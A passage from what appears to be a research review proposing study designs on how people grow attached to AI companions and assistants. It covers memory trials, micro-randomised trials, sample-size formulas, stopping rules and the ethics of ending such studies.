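| Surveys of Character.AI users | 12 months | 1,182, then 439 | None | Surveys only |
| Repeated sessions with the voice agent InteLLA | 10 sessions | 24 | Full | Recordings |
| Randomised trial of a steered model | 4 weeks | 2,028 | Full | Transcripts |
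| Randomised pause from AI assistants | 2 weeks | 625 | Access only | Partial |
| Simulated users in TraDE | One conversation | None | Full | Complete |

The longer studies did not change the product, while those that fully controlled the system lasted a month at most and used a research chatbot that participants had not sought out. No study appears to have randomised an AI's individual disclosures or questions, or hidden an assistant's memory while leaving the assistant in place. Long studies also tend to lack a group that doesn't use AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out this weakness in both a four-week trial and a 12-month panel.

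### Switching memory on or off for months

The most useful missing study would give some new users of a real assistant persistent memory, give others none, and follow them for six months. A provider could run it like this:

1. Invite adults who are new to the product, and tell them that their assistant may or may not remember earlier sessions.
2. Randomly assign each account to full memory, no memory, or a memory that stores practical facts but leaves out emotional disclosures.
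3. Give every group the same model and the same instructions about tone.
4. Survey everyone after one, two, four and six months, including people who have stopped using the assistant.
5. Compare the groups as originally assigned, whatever people went on to do.

New users are the better choice because taking memory away from an established user would mix the effect of having no memory with the effect of losing it. Identical instructions would separate the effects of memory and prompting, which the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues could not do. Comparing the original groups matters because memory may affect who stays.

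The group with practical memory would show whether closeness depends on the assistant remembering emotional disclosures, such as the quarrel with the sister, or whether practical details, such as the jasmine, are enough. If people grew equally close to the assistant in both cases, a provider could stop storing emotional disclosures without making the product feel colder.

People grading the transcripts should see the user's earlier messages in every group. Otherwise, they might count "It happened again" as a deep disclosure only when the assistant remembered what "it" was. The surveys should also ask about other AI products, since people whose assistant doesn't remember them may confide in a different one.

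### Randomising single messages

A memory trial would show what memory does overall, but not which parts of the conversations mattered. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain why with a hypothetical experiment that assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll inflames it, so their conversations differ because of who they are, even though they are in the same condition. Similarly, a lonely user may draw more personal questions from her assistant, so her loneliness could explain both the questions and any closeness that follows.

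A micro-randomised trial avoids this problem by randomising the same person many times. At each suitable moment, software randomly picks one of several actions, and researchers measure what happens soon afterwards. The method comes from health apps. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, for example, software randomly chose a type of supportive text message, or no message, every day for 60 days, and participants rated their mood three hours later.

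*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) used the method with a language model. For five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students practised on simulated patients, and after each session the software randomly chose one of four review activities. The median student did this seven times. Students rated detailed reflection with AI feedback 1.29 points more useful, on a seven-point scale, than general reflection without feedback. But they rated only 91 of their 171 sessions, and after the activity they rated highest, they used strong questions less in the next session. A trial about intimacy should therefore take its main outcome from what people type, which doesn't require them to fill in a form, and should measure later effects as well as immediate reactions.

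In such a trial, a suitable moment might be any message in which the user discloses at least a preference or habit (D2 on TraDE's scale). The model would write its usual reply without disclosures or personal questions, and the software would then add one of four endings with equal probability. If the jasmine user wrote that her sister hadn't rung, the endings might be:

| | No question | Deeper question |
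|---|---|---|
| **No AI disclosure** | Nothing added | "What do you wish she would say?" |
| **AI disclosure** | "I find silences like that hard too." | "I find silences like that hard too. What do you wish she would say?" |

Researchers would then estimate the causal excursion effect, which is the average difference in what follows when the software takes one action rather than another:

effect of asking = average depth after a question − average depth without one

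Suppose 200 users each reach 30 suitable moments, and the assistant adds a question at about half of these 6,000 moments, chosen at random. If the depth of the user's next message averages 2.6 after a question and 2.3 otherwise, asking raised depth by 0.3 levels on average.

Part of that 0.3 would arise simply because people answer questions. It would be stronger evidence if users also began the next session at a greater depth, before the assistant had asked anything. Generated openings would have to be turned off for this measurement, or the software might mention the sister first.

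Such trials can be small when each person is randomized many times. *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* calculated that a four-day trial needed 30 people to detect an effect of 0.2, and 51 to detect one of 0.15. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources* describes a trial that randomizes each person at most twice, so its statistical power comes mainly from the number of people. Someone who confides in an assistant twice a month would contribute little data, so the results would mostly describe people who confide often.

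A single question may also have less effect than months of questions. To measure both, researchers could add questions at 20 percent of suitable moments for some users and 80 percent for others. Comparing moments with and without an added question would show the immediate effect, and comparing the two groups after three months would show whether that effect accumulates or wears off.

### Pauses and memory resets

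Taking an assistant away can show how much people have come to rely on it. Zhao and colleagues paid 625 ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 sites and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. The researchers gave the control group a one-day pause partly to keep dropout similar in both groups, but 86 percent of the 14-day group finished, compared with 74 percent of the control group. The larger payment for the longer pause ($80 against $5.71) may partly explain the difference.

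The design would need changes to measure attachment. Everyone in the study had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the people who would miss it most. Most participants also used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. A full pause takes away help with tasks like drafting and recipes along with the relationship, so it can't show which people miss.

Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, set a stricter standard for attachment than distress at separation. The person must turn to the partner for comfort, prefer it to a similar one, and feel secure enough in its presence to explore or attempt something difficult. Khan and Blagrove suggest testing the preference with a second agent that differs only in having no shared history with the person.

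Resetting an assistant's memory creates almost exactly that agent. For one week, researchers could randomly assign established users to keep their usual assistant, use it with its memory turned off, or have no access to it. If people with the reset assistant missed their usual one nearly as much as people with no assistant did, the shared history would seem to matter more than the service. If they hardly noticed the change, they were probably attached to the service, or not attached at all. Daily questions about stress would show whether people sought out the assistant more on bad days.

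The software should hide the assistant's memory rather than delete it, so that every participant gets it back. Participants could agree beforehand to one interruption at an unannounced time in the next three months. Not knowing the date would keep them from preparing, and they would not be deceived about whether the interruption would happen.

### Linking logs to surveys

Surveys and usage logs can give different results even for how much people use an assistant. Zhao and colleagues found that, two weeks after the pause, the 14-day group reported spending clearly less time with AI than the control group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no reliable difference. The people who shared records may have differed from the other participants, and some participants may also have misjudged how much they used AI.

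Usage logs would also help researchers account for dropout. Only 37 percent of the Character.AI users answered the second survey, and a quarter of those who did had stopped using the app. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout statistically, but such adjustments rely on assumptions about the people who didn't respond. With logs, researchers could check whether those people had quit the app or were using it more than before but ignoring surveys.

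A linked study would need the date of each session, the model version, the user's settings, and the memories the software retrieved before each reply. The provider could grade the transcripts on its own servers and release only the scores, while outside researchers checked a sample that users had agreed to share. This arrangement would also partly protect people like the jasmine user's sister, who never consented.

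### Simulated users with stored memory

Much of the software for long simulations already exists. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) generates sessions spanning weeks to months and updates a stored memory after each one. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested memory, privacy and emotional companionship with 2,000 simulated people. It found that models that scored almost perfectly on existing memory tests still failed to understand users accurately over long periods.

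These projects test whether a system remembers and supports people well, so a system that escalates intimacy could still score high. But their stored memories would suit a version of TraDE that runs over many sessions.

Researchers could run these simulations before a human trial to choose which versions of the memory are worth testing on people for six months. After the trial, they could repeat its random choices with simulated users. If a deeper question raised disclosure by 0.3 levels in people and by 1.2 in the simulation, evaluators would know that the simulated users were too easily led.

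### How many people would a memory trial need?

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference in closeness of 0.1 standard deviations between people with and without memory. The standard formula for two equal groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and d is the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. The 1.96 is the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The 0.842 gives 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The 2 is there because both groups' averages contain random error. With d at 0.1, n is 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. Halving d would quadruple n.

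To finish with 1,570 people per group, researchers must recruit about 1,760 per group if 11 percent drop out, as in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. A six-month study would probably lose more people. If it kept only 37 percent, as in the Character.AI panel, it would need about 4,230 per group, and the larger sample would not correct for any bias in who left.

Measuring each person several times reduces the number, because random ups and downs partly cancel out. But answers from the same person resemble each other, so four answers from one person are worth less than one answer from each of four people. For m measurements with a correlation of r between any two of them, the multiplier is:

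(1 + (m − 1) × r) / m

Averaging four measurements per person, correlated at 0.6, multiplies the required sample size by (1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4, or 0.7. This reduces it to about 1,100 people per group, or 1,235 to allow for 11 percent dropout.

This saving assumes that the groups differ by 0.1 at all four surveys. If the gap grew steadily from zero at the first survey to 0.1 at the last, it would average 0.05, and researchers comparing the averages would need about 4,400 people per group before allowing for dropout. Growing intimacy is likely to look more like the second case, so it would be better to test directly for a difference in growth.

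Imperfect compliance also raises the required sample size. In the pause study, 81 percent of those who completed the 14-day condition fully complied. If 81 percent of people assigned to go without memory did so and the rest used it as normal, a true effect of 0.1 would appear as 0.081. With one measurement, the required sample size would rise from 1,570 to about 2,400.

Finding out who is most affected takes far more people. Researchers would need four times the original number, or 6,280 people per group, to detect that memory's effect is 0.1 standard deviations larger in the lonelier half of users than in the other half. Few universities could recruit that many, but a large provider could.

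### Changes in people and changes in the model

A long study also has to separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person. If one user rates both her comfort in disclosing and her closeness to the assistant at 6 every month, and another rates both at 2, the two ratings correlate perfectly even though neither user has changed. Giving each person their own baseline, as Sumida and colleagues did, removes the lasting differences between people.

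Sumida and colleagues note that a model that separates the two more formally would need more than their 24 students. It would also need at least three rounds of data, one more than the Character.AI panel had. Zhang and colleagues controlled for people's first answers, but one answer is an imperfect measure of a lasting tendency.

A baseline doesn't remove temporary influences, such as a bad week at work. *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education* recommends micro-randomisation for these. The memory trial and the message trial therefore complement each other, since the memory trial follows slow change and the message trial tests a cause.

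The assistant may also change during the study. A six-month study of ChatGPT that started in June 2025 would have measured two models, because GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI also ended developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026. A six-month study that started in November 2025 with a research chatbot built on GPT-4o would therefore have lost its model halfway through.

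The cleanest way to keep model updates from affecting the results is to freeze the model for the length of the study. Researchers can do this with an open-weight model, though it may be weaker than the products people use. A provider that can't delay an update could randomise the week in which each participant receives it. If everyone got the new model on the same day, researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of a holiday or a news story. But if closeness fell in each group just after its own update, the update would be the likely cause.

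### The ethics of making people attached

These experiments could give people a bond they would not otherwise have formed, and then end it. Kirk and colleagues gave participants weekly debriefings, a long explanation at the end, and a button for reporting harm, which people pressed only for technical problems. About 93 percent said they had enjoyed the study, but that is weak evidence of safety, since a participant can enjoy every conversation while seeing less of her friends.

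A longer trial needs stopping rules written in advance. A trained person might contact any participant who mentions suicide, or whose loneliness rises sharply at two surveys in a row. That participant could then leave or move to a less intimate version without losing payment. An independent board could compare the groups every month to decide whether to stop the whole trial. It shouldn't wait for a statistically significant difference in wellbeing, because a trial that needs 1,570 people per group to detect a small effect will not detect it early. The board should also review serious events, such as hospital admissions, one by one. The protocol *Refocusing of Attention on Positive Events Using Monitoring-Based Feedback and Microinterventions* tracks such events throughout a micro-randomised trial for people with chronic pain.

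Excluding vulnerable people makes a trial safer but leaves out those to whom its results may matter most. One compromise is to include them only in comparisons between the ordinary product and a version that asks fewer personal questions or claims fewer feelings, so that nobody gets a more seductive system than the one they already use. A colder assistant could still hurt someone who relies on it, so the stopping rules should also cover the group given the reduced version. Khan and Blagrove suggest studying separation through naturally occurring outages as an alternative to deliberate interruptions.

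No trial should try to make children more attached to an AI. Studies of protective changes, such as removing romantic replies, are easier to defend if both the child and a parent agree to take part. Researchers recruiting adults through small companion apps would need to check ages themselves, because The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found weak age checks on such sites.

Participants should know from the start when and how the study will end. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, while those who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it. Researchers could therefore let each person choose the date of their last session within a set fortnight and tell them plainly whether the assistant will still exist afterwards. They should also control what the assistant says in that session. One of Hiniker's participants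 had decided to delete her companion's app after an exam, but said its farewell "made me second-guess everything".

Ending a study gently reduces the distress that researchers may want to measure. It would be better to measure it during a short, reversible pause midway through the study, and to use the ending only to look after participants. Researchers could check a month later whether anyone was still struggling.

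### Who has the data?

Providers hold almost everything these studies need, including the transcripts and the stored memories. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) examined five large providers and found that users typically can't tell who may see their conversations. Access can be broad at small companies. Noé Campo, who built the companion site Seewa AI in three weeks, can read every conversation on it, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026).

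Independent researchers usually get much less access. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes how companies have reduced, started charging for or removed researchers' access to data and tools. *How AI Companionship Develops* cites limited access to companion apps' data as a reason for studying a purpose-built chatbot instead.

Outside evaluators can learn a good deal about a model without learning anything about its users. For a June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) the finished model, a version without some of its safeguards, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. The listed materials include no user conversations or usage records. Such records aren't needed to test software skills, but an evaluator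 studying escalation would need to see months of interactions between the model and real people.

Providers can share some of what they know about users, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with Transluce. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) presents the argument that the law should require this because, with social media, voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm and missing data delayed action.

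Without a provider's help, researchers can run the message trial on their own chatbot, block assistants with a browser extension, and ask users to donate their chats. They could also run a rough version of the memory trial by paying randomly chosen users of a commercial assistant to switch its memory off. But they could not keep the commercial model from changing, and donated chats would not show which memories the software had retrieved before each reply.
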